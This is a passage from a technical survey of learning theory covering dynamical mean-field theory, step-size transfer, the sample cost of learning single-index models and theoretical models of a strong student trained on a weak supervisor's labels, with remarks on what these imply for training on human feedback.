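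*Dynamical mean-field theory* (DMFT) deals with this by tracking functions of two times. *Disordered Dynamics in High Dimensions* (Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2026) applies it to linear regression with very small steps on a fixed training set. Let h(t) be the difference between one of the target's weights and the student's corresponding weight. The *correlation function* C(t, t′) is the average of h(t)h(t′) over all the weights, and C(t, t) is the generalization error. The *response function* R(t, t′) measures how much of a small push to a weight at time t′ remains at time t. C_Δ and R_Δ are the corresponding functions for the errors on the training examples.

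To derive the equations, imagine adding one input dimension to an already large model. The new weight changes the error on each training example by about 1/√N, and these changes feed back into the new weight's own gradient. Each contribution is tiny, but together they add up to a definite effect, which acts as a memory of the weight's past. The rest of the gradient is a sum of many independent terms, so it behaves as Gaussian noise. The new weight therefore follows

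dh/dt = u(t) − ∫ R_Δ(t, t′) h(t′) dt′,

where the integral runs over all earlier times and the noise u has covariance C_Δ(t, t′)/α. A matching equation for the error on a single training example contains C and R. Nothing distinguishes the new weight from the others, so in the high-dimensional limit every weight independently follows the same process.

The equations are self-consistent, because the correlation and response functions determine the process and are also averages over it. One general method is to guess the functions, simulate many copies of the process, recompute the functions from the copies and repeat until they stop changing. For linear models, a Fourier transform gives the solution directly. *Precise Dynamics of Diagonal Linear Networks* (2025) also derives two correlation and two response functions for a different model.

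For linear regression, the result shows at what point in training overfitting increases the error. The example below uses α = 1, where the unpenalized least-squares fit has unlimited error, and noise of variance 0.1. One unit of time is how long the student takes to close 63% of the gap along a direction in which the training inputs have variance 1.

| Training time | Error on the training labels | Generalization error |
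|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.13 | 0.41 |
| 6 | 0.023 | 0.28 |
| 100 | 0.004 | 0.65 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 2.05 |

The generalization error is lowest at about t = 6, where it nearly matches the 0.27 obtained with the best penalty. Gradient descent learns fastest along the directions in which the training inputs vary most and slowest along those in which they vary least. Fitting noise along the slow directions takes very large weights, which stopping early mostly avoids.

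Without label noise, the generalization error in this model can only fall during training. Bordelon and Pehlevan show that it can rise, even without label noise, if the student receives a fixed random projection of the inputs and has about as many parameters as there are training examples.

The rigorous version of DMFT covers only a fixed number of training steps. *Learning single index model with gradient descent* (Chen and Shen, 2025) reports that a randomly initialized student typically needs about log n steps to align with a single hidden direction, where n is the number of examples, so the theory does not cover this early phase. Chen and Shen avoid the problem by starting from the leading eigenvector of a matrix built from the data, an estimate that already overlaps with the target. From there, under suitable conditions, they can characterize both the path of training and its end point.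 Fine-tuning also starts from an informed position, but the result does not carry over directly because nobody constructs a pretrained model's weights from the fine-tuning data in this way.

### Fixed features or feature learning

*Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) describes DMFT for deep networks as shifting the focus from weights to features. The theory tracks the similarities between the network's internal responses to pairs of examples, at pairs of times. The main finding is that how weights and step sizes scale with width determines whether these similarities change at all.

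In a wide network, how the output is scaled determines whether features change during training. Suppose a network adds up the contributions of N hidden units and divides the sum by √N. To change the output by 1, each unit has to shift its contribution by only 1/√N, or 0.01 for 10,000 units. A very wide network can therefore fit its labels while its features stay practically fixed. If it divides by N instead, each unit has to shift its contribution by 1, so fitting the labels requires new features. The step size must then grow in proportion to N, or training would stall.

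*Self-Consistent Dynamical Field Theory of Kernel Evolution in Wide Neural Networks* (Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2022) connects the two cases with one number, γ₀. The network divides its output by γ₀N, and its step size is proportional to γ₀²N. At infinite width N, the input to each hidden neuron is a random initial part plus γ₀ times a memory term that contains the earlier training errors. At γ₀ = 0, the memory term vanishes and the features never change. In a two-layer linear network with uncorrelated inputs, the similarity matrix grows only along the direction of the labels, from 1 to √(1 + γ₀²y²), where y is the length of the label vector. For y = 1, it grows by 0.5% at γ₀ = 0.1 and to more than three times its initial value at γ₀ = 3.

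The predictions were accurate at moderate widths. For a small image-recognition network trained on ten pictures, theory and simulation agreed almost perfectly at widths of about 500 and above. Convolutional networks with 250 and 500 channels also had nearly the same loss curves at equal γ₀. But the calculation needs matrices with one row for every combination of example and time step. Ten examples and 100 steps give 1,000 rows, while 10,000 examples and 1,000 steps give ten million. The theory also averages over initial weights for a single fixed dataset, so it gives no formula for how error depends on the number of examples.

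*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin et al., 2026) reproduces a teacher-student experiment that shows both regimes at finite width. A student with 200 hidden units learned from a target with three. With a small multiplier on the output, the student's weight vectors grew and clustered around the target's three directions. With a multiplier 300 times larger, the loss also fell, but the weights barely moved.

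Experiments are needed to determine which regime describes alignment training. Simon and colleagues cite work by Malladi and colleagues (2023) and Ren and Sutherland (2025) as evidence that fine-tuning language models is nearly linear in the weights. If that holds for fine-tuning on a supervisor's labels, the fixed-feature models of the previous section are a reasonable guide to it, though a poor one to pretraining.

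### When learning ends and overfitting begins

The linear example overfits gradually, but in networks that learn features, generalization and overfitting can occur at different stages of training. In *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*, Montanari and Urbani (2025) apply DMFT to a network with m hidden units trained on a fixed dataset. The labels depend on one hidden direction plus independent noise. To make the equations tractable, they replace the network's errors with Gaussian random functions of the weights that have the same mean and covariance. The results agree well with simulations of ordinary networks.

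If the output weights start small, training has three stages. In the first, which takes a time of order 1, the hidden units turn towards the true direction, and the errors on training and new inputs fall together. In the second, the output weights grow slowly while the error on new inputs stays roughly constant. In the third, which begins at a time of order m, the network fits the noise, its training error goes to zero and its error on new inputs rises. Overfitting starts this late because the output weights must reach order √m to fit the noise, which takes a time of order m.

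In the third stage the network also loses what it had learned. The hidden units' overlap with the true direction falls to about 1/√m, and the error on new inputs approaches that of a fixed-feature method. Montanari and Urbani call this feature unlearning. A network whose output weights start at order √m largely skips the useful stage. It learns the best linear approximation to the target and then fits noise.

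In this theory, larger networks overfit later when the ratio of examples to weights is held constant, which means a network with twice as many hidden units also gets twice as many examples. This does not imply that a larger model can safely train for longer on the same set of human labels. The proof also covers a shorter training time than the prediction. Montanari and Urbani prove that the gap between training and test error stays small for times well below m^(1/4). Ignoring constants, that is 10 for a network with 10,000 hidden units, whereas the DMFT prediction is 10,000.

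Like collecting more labels, stopping training before the third stage protects against a supervisor's careless errors but not necessarily against bias. If a biased supervisor's labels follow a single direction of their own, the network learns that direction in the first stage. A later section covers whether a student with a weak supervisor can gain by stopping even earlier.

### Carrying step sizes from small to large networks

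The clearest practical result of this work is a method for choosing step sizes in very large networks, where tuning them directly takes a lot of compute. In the usual parametrization, the best step size falls as the network gets wider, so a value tuned on a small network is too large for a wide one. The *maximal-update parametrization*, or μP, sets each step size to a constant times a power of the width, with the powers chosen so that the network keeps learning features at infinite width. A developer can then tune the constant on a small network and use it for a large one.

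Simon and colleagues show the effect for transformers, the architecture of current language models, trained on a small collection of Wikipedia text. As the models got wider, the best learning rate fell in the usual parametrization but stayed almost constant in μP.

The theory does not fully explain why this works so well. It describes the limit of infinite width, while the width of real models is far smaller than the size of their datasets. Success in practice depends on how quickly the best step size settles as width increases. Simon and colleagues cite Noci and colleagues (2024), Ghosh and colleagues (2025) and Hayou (2025) for evidence that a few statistics of the network settle early as width increases and approximately determine the best step size. It is less clear how to take the limit of large depth. Dividing each layer's contribution by the depth gives one limit, and dividing it by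 the square root of the depth gives another. Dey and colleagues (2025) found that transformers in these two limits reach qualitatively different solutions, and Simon and colleagues consider it unclear which limit is more important to study.

For alignment research, μP is mainly useful for comparing models of different sizes. Suppose an experiment trains a small and a large student on the same supervisor's labels with the same step size. In the usual parametrization, the large student may do worse simply because the step size doesn't suit it, and the experimenter could mistake this for an effect of scale on oversight. μP removes much of this problem, at least when the students differ in width.

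Simon and colleagues argue that a theory of training could identify the variables that regulators and overseers need to watch, and test the assumptions behind attempts to read a network's internal mechanisms. Both are aims for future work. The evidence for μP concerns the step size that gives the lowest loss. Two models with well-chosen step sizes can differ in which of a supervisor's mistakes they copy, so a developer who carries a step size over from a small model still has to measure the large model's behaviour directly.

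## Calculating how many examples a hidden rule takes

The plateaus in Saad and Solla's equations end after a number of examples per dimension that grows only like log N. Other targets hold up training for far longer, because their labels hardly correlate with anything an untrained student computes. The delay is easiest to calculate for a *single-index model*, a target that depends on the input through one hidden direction:

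y = f(w\*·x).

Here x has d independent Gaussian components (d is the N of the earlier formulas), w\* has length 1, and f is a curve called the link function. The perceptron is the single-index model whose link is the sign function. A *multi-index model* has several hidden directions. w\* consists of d unknown numbers, and for some links a few examples per dimension are enough to find it, but for others gradient descent needs hundreds or thousands of times more.

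### The information exponent

The weighted sum z = w\*·x is a standard Gaussian variable, and the Hermite polynomials of z are uncorrelated with one another. After the constant, the first four are z, z² − 1, z³ − 3z and z⁴ − 6z² + 3. Any link with finite variance is a constant plus a weighted sum of these polynomials. The *information exponent* k is the lowest degree with a nonzero weight in this sum. The term comes from *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference* (Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath, 2020).

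The exponent k determines which simple statistics reveal the direction w\*. If k = 1, the labels correlate with single input components, so the Hebbian sum of inputs times labels points along w\*. If k = 2, that sum averages to zero, but the labels still correlate with products of two components. If k = 3, the labels correlate only with products of three or more components.

Small changes to the link can change k. The link z³ has k = 1 because it equals (z³ − 3z) + 3z, which includes the linear term 3z. Subtracting that term raises k to 3. Standard activation functions such as the sigmoid and ReLU have k = 1, while z² and |z| have k = 2.

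### Why a random start is slow

A random starting vector's overlap m with w\* is only about 1/√d, or 0.03 in 1,000 dimensions, because its squared overlaps with d perpendicular directions add up to 1.

Suppose the link is z³ − 3z, and the student knows this and has to learn only the direction. The student's mean squared error is 12(1 − m³). At m = 0.03, the error is only 0.003% below its value at m = 0. The slope that drives training is proportional to m², so at the start it is about a thousandth of its value near the target. For a general link, the slope near m = 0 is proportional to m^(k−1).

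One-pass gradient descent estimates this slope from single examples, which are noisy. Up to constant factors, a step of size δ raises the overlap by δm^(k−1)/d on average. The step also moves the weights randomly in all the other directions, and rescaling them to length 1 then lowers the overlap by δ²m/d. The gain exceeds the loss only if δ is below about m^(k−2). With steps of that size, increasing m by a constant factor takes about d/m^(2(k−2)) examples. For k ≥ 3, almost all the examples are used at the start, where m is 1/√d and this number is about d^(k−1).

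For z³ − 3z in 1,000 dimensions, k is 3, so the student needs on the order of d² = 1,000,000 examples to find 1,000 unknowns. With k = 4, it would need on the order of d³, or a billion.

Ben Arous and colleagues proved that this many examples is enough, up to logarithmic factors, and that with far fewer the overlap stays close to zero. The number needed is of order d for k = 1 and d log d for k = 2. They assume a positive starting overlap, which half of all random starts have. They also proved that once the overlap reaches a fixed value such as 0.1, training needs only order d more examples for every k. For k of 2 or more, the initial search therefore uses nearly all the data.

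In their simulations with z³ − 3z in 3,000 dimensions, runs from random starts spent almost all of their 30,000 examples per dimension reaching a sizable overlap. When the student started with an overlap of 0.5, it converged within 500 examples per dimension.

A student that assumes the wrong link can get stuck even when some information about the direction is available. In one of Ben Arous and colleagues' examples, the target combines Hermite polynomials of degrees 2 and 4, and the student's link has the wrong sign on the degree-4 part. The student finds the direction about as fast as for any k = 2 target, but its overlap with that direction stops rising at 0.71. A linear student trained on z² − 1 never finds the direction.

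### How the count depends on the algorithm

Fewer than a million examples can determine w\*. *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models* (Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues, 2024) shows that order d examples are enough for a student that can try every direction. But the number of directions to try grows exponentially with d, which leaves the question of how close a practical method can come to order d examples.

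Part of the inefficiency comes from the squared loss. The label y enters its gradient only as a multiplier, so gradient descent learns about w\* only through averages of y times some function of x. Methods limited to these averages, which theorists call correlational queries, need about d^(k/2) examples. In the case here, that is d^1.5, or about 32,000. According to *Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?* (2026), stochastic gradient descent needs only about that many if it first smooths the loss by averaging it over nearby weights.

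A method that transforms the labels first can do better. For z³ − 3z, the label is above 2 exactly when z is above 2, and likewise for below −2. The method can therefore replace labels above 2 with +1, labels below −2 with −1, and all others with 0. The new labels correlate directly with z, so their information exponent is 1. The Hebbian sum now works, and the same calculation as for the perceptron gives an overlap of 1/√(1 + 3.9d/n) after n examples. With 10,000 examples in 1,000 dimensions, the overlap is 0.85, although only about 455 of the examples contribute to the sum.

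Damian and colleagues define the *generative exponent* k\* as the lowest information exponent that any transformation of the labels can achieve, so it is never above k. For polynomial links, k\* is 2 if the polynomial is even and 1 otherwise. For example, z³ − 3z has k = 3 but k\* = 1. They give an efficient algorithm that needs order d examples when k\* is 1 or 2, and order d^(k\*/2) when it is larger. They also show that two broad classes of efficient algorithms cannot do better.

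Some links still require many examples under every transformation. The link z²·exp(−z²) has k\* = 4, so these algorithms need order d² examples, while exhaustive search needs order d. Algorithms outside the two classes can sometimes succeed with fewer examples than the bound requires. Methods based on lattice reduction, a technique from number theory, do so for certain links with noiseless labels.

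**Using each example twice.** Arnaboldi, Dandi and colleagues (2024), in *Repetita Iuvant*, analyse a student that takes two gradient steps on each example before moving on. This in effect makes the student transform the labels itself, so nobody has to choose the transformation by hand. The first step adds a small multiple of y·x to the weights. Because x·x is about d, this shifts the student's weighted sum for that example by an amount proportional to y. The second gradient depends on the shifted sum through the slope of the activation function, so it depends nonlinearly on y.

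Using each example twice reduces the number of examples needed from order d² to order d for z³ − 3z, and from order d³ to about d log d for z⁴ − 6z² + 3. Arnaboldi and colleagues expect the same effect when the two uses are an epoch apart. *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks* (2024) had already found this effect for two passes over one large batch, though the exceptions include symmetric functions.

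**Taking larger steps.** *From Information to Generative Exponent* (Tsiolis, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2025) shows that reusing examples doesn't help if the steps are too small. One of its algorithms updates the output weight with step size η, then updates the hidden weights on the same example, which brings y² into the update. For z³ − 3z, squaring the labels lowers the exponent from 3 to 2. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the algorithm needs d² or d/η² examples in d dimensions, whichever is smaller. In 1,000 dimensions, η has no effect below about 0.03. The algorithm needs about 100,000 examples at η = 0.1 and about 1,000 at η = 1. The paper's simulation in 50 dimensions showed the same two regimes.

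| Method, for the link z³ − 3z | Examples, up to constants and logarithms | In 1,000 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| One-pass gradient descent | d² | 1,000,000 |
| One-pass gradient descent on a smoothed loss | d^1.5 | 32,000 |
| Transformed labels | d | 1,000 |
| Two steps per example, the first one large enough | d | 1,000 |
| Exhaustive search | d | 1,000 |

The constants matter in practice. The label transformation above needs about ten times the number in the table to reach an overlap of 0.85.

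For even links, no transformation lowers the exponent below 2, so the only possible reduction in examples is a factor of log d, about 7 in 1,000 dimensions. *Full-Batch Gradient Descent Outperforms One-Pass SGD* (Kovačević, Ji and colleagues, 2026) examines whether full-batch training, which uses all the data at every step, achieves this reduction. With the link z² and a loss that rewards correlation between output and label, it does not, because the few examples with the largest labels dominate the gradient and pull the weights towards themselves. If the link levels off at large values, full-batch training succeeds with order d examples, while one-pass training still needs order d log d.

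### Several hidden directions

With more than one hidden direction, the cost depends on the order in which a student can find them. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, compare two targets whose inputs are all +1 or −1:

z₁z₂z₃z₄ and z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄.

The product and the sum each depend on four unknown inputs out of d. In the product, no group of fewer than four inputs correlates with the label, so the student has to find all four together. In the sum, z₁ correlates with the label by itself. Once the student has found z₁, it can use the term z₁z₂ to find z₂, and then use each later term to find the next input.

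The *leap complexity* L is the largest number of new inputs that the student has to find at once when it learns the terms in the best possible order. It is 4 for the product and 1 for the staircase. For Gaussian inputs, the count includes the degree of each Hermite polynomial, so a target with the single term z³ − 3z has a leap of 3, the same as its information exponent. Abbe and colleagues conjecture that one-pass gradient descent needs about d^(L−1) examples, or order d if L is 1. With 1,000 inputs, that would be about a billion for the product and a thousand for the staircase. Adding terms to a rule can therefore greatly reduce the number of examples that gradient descent needs. A method with fixed features gets no such help from the added terms, and needs order d⁴ examples for both rules.

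Abbe and colleagues proved a version of the conjecture for certain targets with Gaussian inputs, using a two-layer network trained one layer at a time. They also trained both layers together on a target with leaps of 1, 4, 4 and 5. The error fell in steps, with long plateaus before the network learned the next group of inputs.

Reusing data changes which targets are hard, but the order of learning still matters. Arnaboldi and colleagues show that the sign of z₁z₂z₃, with Gaussian inputs, stays hard even when the student uses each example twice. In their simulations, adding z₁² − 1 to the labels let the student find z₁ and then the other two directions, in about d log d steps.

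### Lower bounds for ordinary gradient descent

Until recently, proofs that gradient descent needs d^(k−1) examples covered only modified versions of it. Ben Arous and colleagues analyze a version that takes very small steps and rescales the weights to length 1 after each one. Other proofs assume that an adversary chooses the noise in the gradients, which can make a problem look harder than it is.

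Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries*, prove the bound for unmodified stochastic gradient descent on two-layer networks. While the weights' overlap with the hidden direction is small, noise dominates the gradients and the weights follow something close to a random walk with no preferred direction. The overlap stays near 1/√d for about d^(k−1) steps. For k = 3, the proof holds for step sizes up to about d^(−1/2), whereas the earlier analysis required step sizes no larger than about d^(−3/2). The bound extends to deeper networks if rare, very large gradients do not dominate training.

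The theorem assumes Gaussian inputs, a loss based on correlation, a single use of each example and a target with bounded values. It therefore doesn't cover z³ − 3z, which is unbounded, and it doesn't contradict the savings from reusing examples.

Barzilai and Shamir also show that a low information exponent does not guarantee fast learning. The target sin(u·x), where u has length √d, has information exponent k = 1, but its linear part is exponentially small in d. Ordinary gradient descent cannot learn this target in a number of steps polynomial in d, even if the student's units are sines and could represent it exactly.

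### Consequences for training on human labels

As in the hard phase of the ±1 perceptron, a student can miss a rule that is fully present in the labels. Suppose a rater's score is z₁ + (z₂³ − 3z₂), where z₁ is an irrelevant property such as length and z₂³ − 3z₂ is the correct judgement, which accounts for six sevenths of the variance in the scores. According to Arnaboldi and colleagues, one-pass gradient descent in d dimensions needs order d examples to find z₁ but order d² to find z₂. In 1,000 dimensions, a student trained on 100,000 such scores would probably have learned the rater's bias and nothing else. Its error would have fallen by a seventh and then levelled off, and a developer could easily mistake the remaining error for noise. Before concluding that the labels are uninformative, a developer would do well to train on them again with larger steps, repeated passes or a different loss.

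The starting point matters at least as much as the algorithm. For k = 3, the estimate d/m^(2(k−2)) becomes d/m². In 1,000 dimensions, raising the starting overlap from 0.03 to 0.1 reduces the number of examples needed from a million to about 100,000, and an overlap of 0.5 reduces it to a few thousand. If pretraining gives a language model such a start, the model no longer needs most of the examples counted above, but this applies only to directions it has already partly learned. In the rater example, a model that starts with an overlap of 0.5 with z₂ could learn the correct judgement almost as quickly as the bias.

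None of these formulas gives the number of preference labels that a pretrained model needs. Nobody knows the information exponent of a human judgement or the relevant d, and the definitions assume Gaussian inputs. Even in the idealized model, the exponent can be misleading at realistic sizes. For example, the link z³ − 2.9z is the sum of z³ − 3z and 0.1z. The 0.1z term gives it k = 1, which suggests that learning it takes on the order of d examples. But in 1,000 dimensions that term contributes less to the slope at a random start than z³ − 3z does, so the number of examples needed is closer to the number for z³ − 3z alone.

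The formulas also assume that the inputs do not depend on the student. Developers often collect comparisons between outputs of the model they are training, so what the model has learned affects which examples it sees next. Rajaraman and Han (2026), in *Interactive Learning of Single-Index Models via Stochastic Gradient Descent*, study a learner that chooses inputs close to its current estimate of w\* and receives a noisy reward for each. They find that the information exponent no longer predicts how well gradient descent does. For the link z³, with inputs of length 1, the learner needs about d³ trials to get past the initial search, while any method that fixes its inputs in advance needs at least order d⁴.

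## Modelling a strong student trained by a weak supervisor

With enough labels, the Hebbian student of a biased supervisor becomes a copy of it. A student can do better only if something besides the labels helps it separate the target from the supervisor's errors. Models of weak-to-strong generalization differ mainly in what provides this help.

### A student that uses fewer dimensions

If a supervisor's weight vector v has an overlap of 0.8 with the target w\*, the supervisor mislabels 20.5% of inputs. In this case v = 0.8w\* + 0.6u, where u is a unit vector perpendicular to w\*. The student uses only the part of each input that lies in a subspace that contains w\* and has a tenth of the dimensions. After training on many of the supervisor's labels, a Hebbian student's weights point along the projection of v onto this subspace.

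If u points in a random direction, only about a tenth of its squared length lies inside the subspace. The student keeps all of 0.8w\* but an error of length only 0.19, so its overlap with the target is 0.8/√(0.8² + 0.19²) = 0.97. It mislabels 7.4% of inputs, about a third as many as its supervisor. If u lies entirely inside the subspace, the student's overlap stays at 0.8. In general, for a supervisor with overlap R and a fraction f of its squared error inside the subspace,

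student's overlap = R / √(R² + f(1 − R²)).

As in Li and Cai's result, the student inherits only the errors that it can represent.

Learning only within the subspace also means the student needs fewer labels. With ten labels per input dimension, it has a hundred per dimension of its subspace, and its overlap is already 0.96 if the supervisor's error is spread evenly. A student that uses all the dimensions reaches only 0.74.

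The student can beat its supervisor even with imperfect knowledge, as long as the subspace contains more than about 69% of the target's squared length. If it contains 90%, the overlap is 0.92.

A student can learn well from a supervisor that is barely better than chance. Suppose the supervisor's overlap is 0.05, so that it mislabels 48% of inputs, and the student's subspace has one ten-thousandth of the full space's dimensions. If the supervisor's error is spread evenly, the student's overlap approaches 0.98 and its error 6%. However, the student needs more than 600 labels per dimension of the subspace before sampling noise drops below the signal. Wu and Sahai prove a similar result for classification. Their supervisor's labels are asymptotically no better than guesses, but under certain conditions the student still goes from guessing to perfect generalization.

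### Early stopping in wide networks

In the subspace example, the student starts with the relevant subspace. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) shows that a student can also surpass its supervisor when the two differ only in width. Both are two-layer networks with random hidden units, and training changes only the output weights.

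The model has two stages. First, the supervisor learns from unlimited correct labels until its output weights are the best possible, so its only weakness is its small number of hidden units. Then a much wider student, whose output weights start at zero, trains on unlimited inputs labelled by the supervisor. Oliveira and Paquette use the same set-up with an infinitely wide student.

If the student trains to the end, it reproduces the supervisor exactly, including its mistakes. Any improvement has to come from stopping early, which can help because a wide network learns simple functions first. For inputs spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions, a network of ReLU units learns linear functions of the input, then quadratic ones, then functions of degree 4 and higher. Each additional degree takes about d times longer. A narrow supervisor trained to fit a linear function also produces many small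 higher-degree terms that it can't cancel. Stopping the student once it has learned the linear functions in effect restricts it to a subspace that contains the target, so it learns the target and few of these terms.

Oliveira and Paquette calculate the student's error at every stopping time. Suppose that the target has a mean square of 1 and consists of functions of a single degree, which the student learns at rate ψ. Let L be the supervisor's mean squared error. Their formula then reduces to

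student's error = [L + (1 − L)·e^(−ψt)]² + L(1 − L)·F(t).

The first term is the *bias*, the error that would remain after averaging over many supervisors with different random hidden units. It falls as the student learns the target. The second term is the *variance*, the error that comes from one supervisor's particular hidden units. F(t) is the share of this error that the student has copied by time t, and it rises from 0 to 1. At t = 0 the student's error is 1. As t goes to infinity, the sum of the two terms approaches L.

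If α is larger than k, a supervisor with d^α hidden units has an error of order d^(k−α) on a target of degree k. For example, with a linear target in d = 100 dimensions and d² = 10,000 hidden units, the supervisor's error is of order 0.01 and the best student's is of order 0.0001. These orders leave out constant factors, which are small for ReLU units. Solving Oliveira and Paquette's equations at this size gives a supervisor error of 0.0008 and the student errors below. One unit of time is how long the student takes to close 63% of the gap on linear functions.

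| Training time | Student's error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.019 |
| 5 | 0.000057 |
| 10 | 0.000001 |
| 100 | 0.000016 |
| 1,000 | 0.000069 |
| no stopping | 0.0008 |

The student's error is less than a tenth of the supervisor's at any stopping time between 5 and 1,000, so the stopping time doesn't have to be precise. The student has copied about 0.03% of the supervisor-specific error at time 10 and about 9% at time 1,000.

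### Why the error cannot fall below the square

The best error in the table is close to L², the square of the supervisor's error L, and no stopping time in this model can bring the student's error below L². For a target of a single degree, this follows from the supervisor having the best possible output weights. Multiplying its output by a constant cannot improve it, so the output equals (1 − L) times the target, plus an unrelated part with mean square L(1 − L). The student starts at zero and moves towards this output without overshooting, so the target's coefficient in the student's output never exceeds 1 − L. The student therefore misses at least a fraction L of the target, so its squared error is at least L² even if it copies none of the unrelated part.

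Oliveira and Paquette prove the bound for their formulas with any target and any activation function. Medvedev and colleagues had already proved a slightly weaker version, three quarters of the square, for the random networks themselves. Their proof assumes the student starts from zero, so the bound does not apply to a pretrained student whose initial outputs already resemble the target.

The bound also matters less for oversight than it first appears to. For a target of a single degree, the unavoidable error comes entirely from shrinkage of the student's output, which rescaling by 1/(1 − L) would remove. This shrinkage wouldn't affect a reward model that only has to rank answers. This is one reason Wu and Sahai's student can go from guessing to perfect classification without contradicting the bound.

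Oliveira and Paquette show that, under their assumptions, a student can reach the square, up to a constant factor, when the target has a single degree and the supervisor is wide enough to learn it. The student must stop training after it learns the target's degree and well before it reaches the degrees that contain most of the supervisor's error. The result also holds for other activation functions, though they change which degrees the network can learn. With tanh units, for instance, it can learn only odd degrees.

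Targets that mix several degrees can miss the bound. In one of Oliveira and Paquette's examples, the target is mainly quadratic, with a degree-4 part that accounts for a share of order 1/d of its mean square. The supervisor has d³ units, enough to learn the quadratic part but not the degree-4 part. Its error is of order 1/d, and even the best student can reduce this only by a constant factor. The supervisor's labels contain almost no information about the degree-4 part, and stopping the student's training early doesn't add any.

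The other way is a conflict over when to stop training. With d⁵ units, the supervisor can learn both parts. If the degree-4 part makes up a share of order d^(−5) of the target, the supervisor's error is of order d^(−3). By the time the student has learned that small part, it has also copied degree-4 errors that the supervisor makes on the quadratic part. The best student error is then of order d^(−5) instead of d^(−6), which is still much smaller than the supervisor's. For d = 100, this means 10^(−10) instead of 10^(−12), up to constants. More generally, if the supervisor can learn every part of the target, the student improves on it by at least a power of d over a range of stopping times.

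Oliveira and Paquette's results are sharper than the earlier ones but less certain. For ReLU networks, Medvedev and colleagues prove that the student's error is at most of order L^1.49 when the supervisor has at least about d^(2k) units. The fitted exponents in their simulations were 1.85 and 2.03, so the student seems to do better than the bound guarantees. Oliveira and Paquette obtain an exponent of 2 for any supervisor with more than about d^k units, but they assume the random features behave like Gaussian variables with the same covariance. Their formulas closely match simulations in up to 28 dimensions.

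The kind of mistake the supervisor makes is probably the part of this model that transfers least well to human supervision. In the model, the supervisor's errors come from its random hidden units, so most of them are more complicated than the target and the student learns them later. Human errors can be simpler than the correct judgement, as with the raters who favour long answers. If that preference is linear in the input and the correct judgement is quadratic, a student in 100 dimensions learns the preference about 160 times faster, so at no point in training has it learned the judgement without the preference.

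### Ridge regression

A penalty on large weights has much the same effect as early stopping, and it lets the supervisor learn from a limited number of noisy labels. Moniri and Hassani analyse a linear supervisor and a linear student, with Gaussian inputs that vary equally in every direction. They prove that if the supervisor's penalty is at or above its best value, a student with an ordinary ridge penalty can never outperform the supervisor.

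Suppose the target has length 1 in 500 dimensions and the supervisor learns from 2,000 labels with noise of variance 1. Without a penalty, the supervisor's generalization error is 0.33. A student with unlimited supervisor-labelled inputs and the right penalty lowers it to 0.25. The supervisor could have reached 0.24 by choosing its own penalty well, so the student has only made up for the supervisor's lack of a penalty. A student with fewer labelled inputs than dimensions outperforms the supervisor only for penalties within a certain range, and in some cases for none.

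This result differs from those for wide networks, where the student beats a supervisor that has the best possible output weights, because the inputs differ. When inputs vary equally in every direction, an ordinary penalty shrinks the target and the supervisor's errors by the same proportion. In the wide network, the target lies among the functions that the student learns quickly, but most of the supervisor's errors do not.

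Moniri and Hassani's second student has this kind of advantage because its penalty hardly affects one direction, which it learned in pretraining. If that direction coincides with the target, a very large penalty removes everything else. With the well-tuned supervisor above, the student's error then falls from 0.236 to 0.056, which is exactly 0.236 squared. The error is squared for the same reason as in wide networks, since rescaling can't improve a supervisor with the best penalty either. If the pretrained direction has an overlap of 0.98 with the target, the best error is about 0.09.

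**Comparison with correct labels.** *High-dimensional Analysis of Knowledge Distillation* (Ildiz, Gozeten and colleagues, 2024) shows that a student can learn more from a weak supervisor than from correct labels. The student in this model has fewer examples than weights and fits its labels exactly, without a regularization penalty. The part of the target along low-variance directions then acts like label noise, as Atanasov and colleagues found. A supervisor that lacks these low-variance features can help because its labels omit that part of the target.

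In one of their examples, the variance of the i-th feature falls as i^(−2) and its contribution to the target's mean square falls as i^(−1.5). The best supervisor of this kind uses only about as many features as the student has examples. In the limit of many features and examples, their formulas give a student trained on this supervisor's labels an error 36% lower than one trained on correct labels. The reduction is the same at every sample size, and both errors fall as 1/√n, where n is the number of examples. Ildiz and colleagues prove that even the best possible supervisor cannot improve this exponent.

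The advantage of weak labels over correct ones requires a supervisor that omits the right features. When Ildiz and colleagues trained an image classifier on labels from three small convolutional networks, it outperformed all three but did worse than when trained on the correct labels. They attribute the worse result to the small networks not selecting features as the theory requires.

*Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that a student can have a better scaling exponent than its supervisor, meaning that its error falls faster as the supervisor receives more data, if the two networks can have different penalties and widths. The supervisor is a random-feature network that learns from a limited number of noisy labels. When it is badly tuned, its error may not fall at all with more data, while the student's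 error can still fall at the best possible rate. No student improves on the exponent of an optimally tuned supervisor.

The ridge results and Moniri and Hassani's theorem agree that a student without additional information about the target mainly corrects bad tuning. Oliveira and Paquette's student gains more because its supervisor has unlimited correct labels and is limited only by its number of hidden units, and the student has many more of those. Correct labels are scarce in human oversight, so the ridge models are probably the better guide there.

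### Students that learn features

In all these models, training changes only how the student combines its existing features. The closest theoretical account of a student that learns new ones is Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They model a reward that adds up several tasks,

r\*(x) = r₁(θ₁·x) + r₂(θ₂·x) + …,

where each task depends on one hidden direction θ in d dimensions. From pretraining, the student knows a subspace with s dimensions for each task but not the direction within it. Moniri and Hassani had earlier analysed a single gradient step for a student that knows one hidden direction exactly and learns another from its supervisor. Awano and Suzuki follow many steps, and their student has to find the direction itself.

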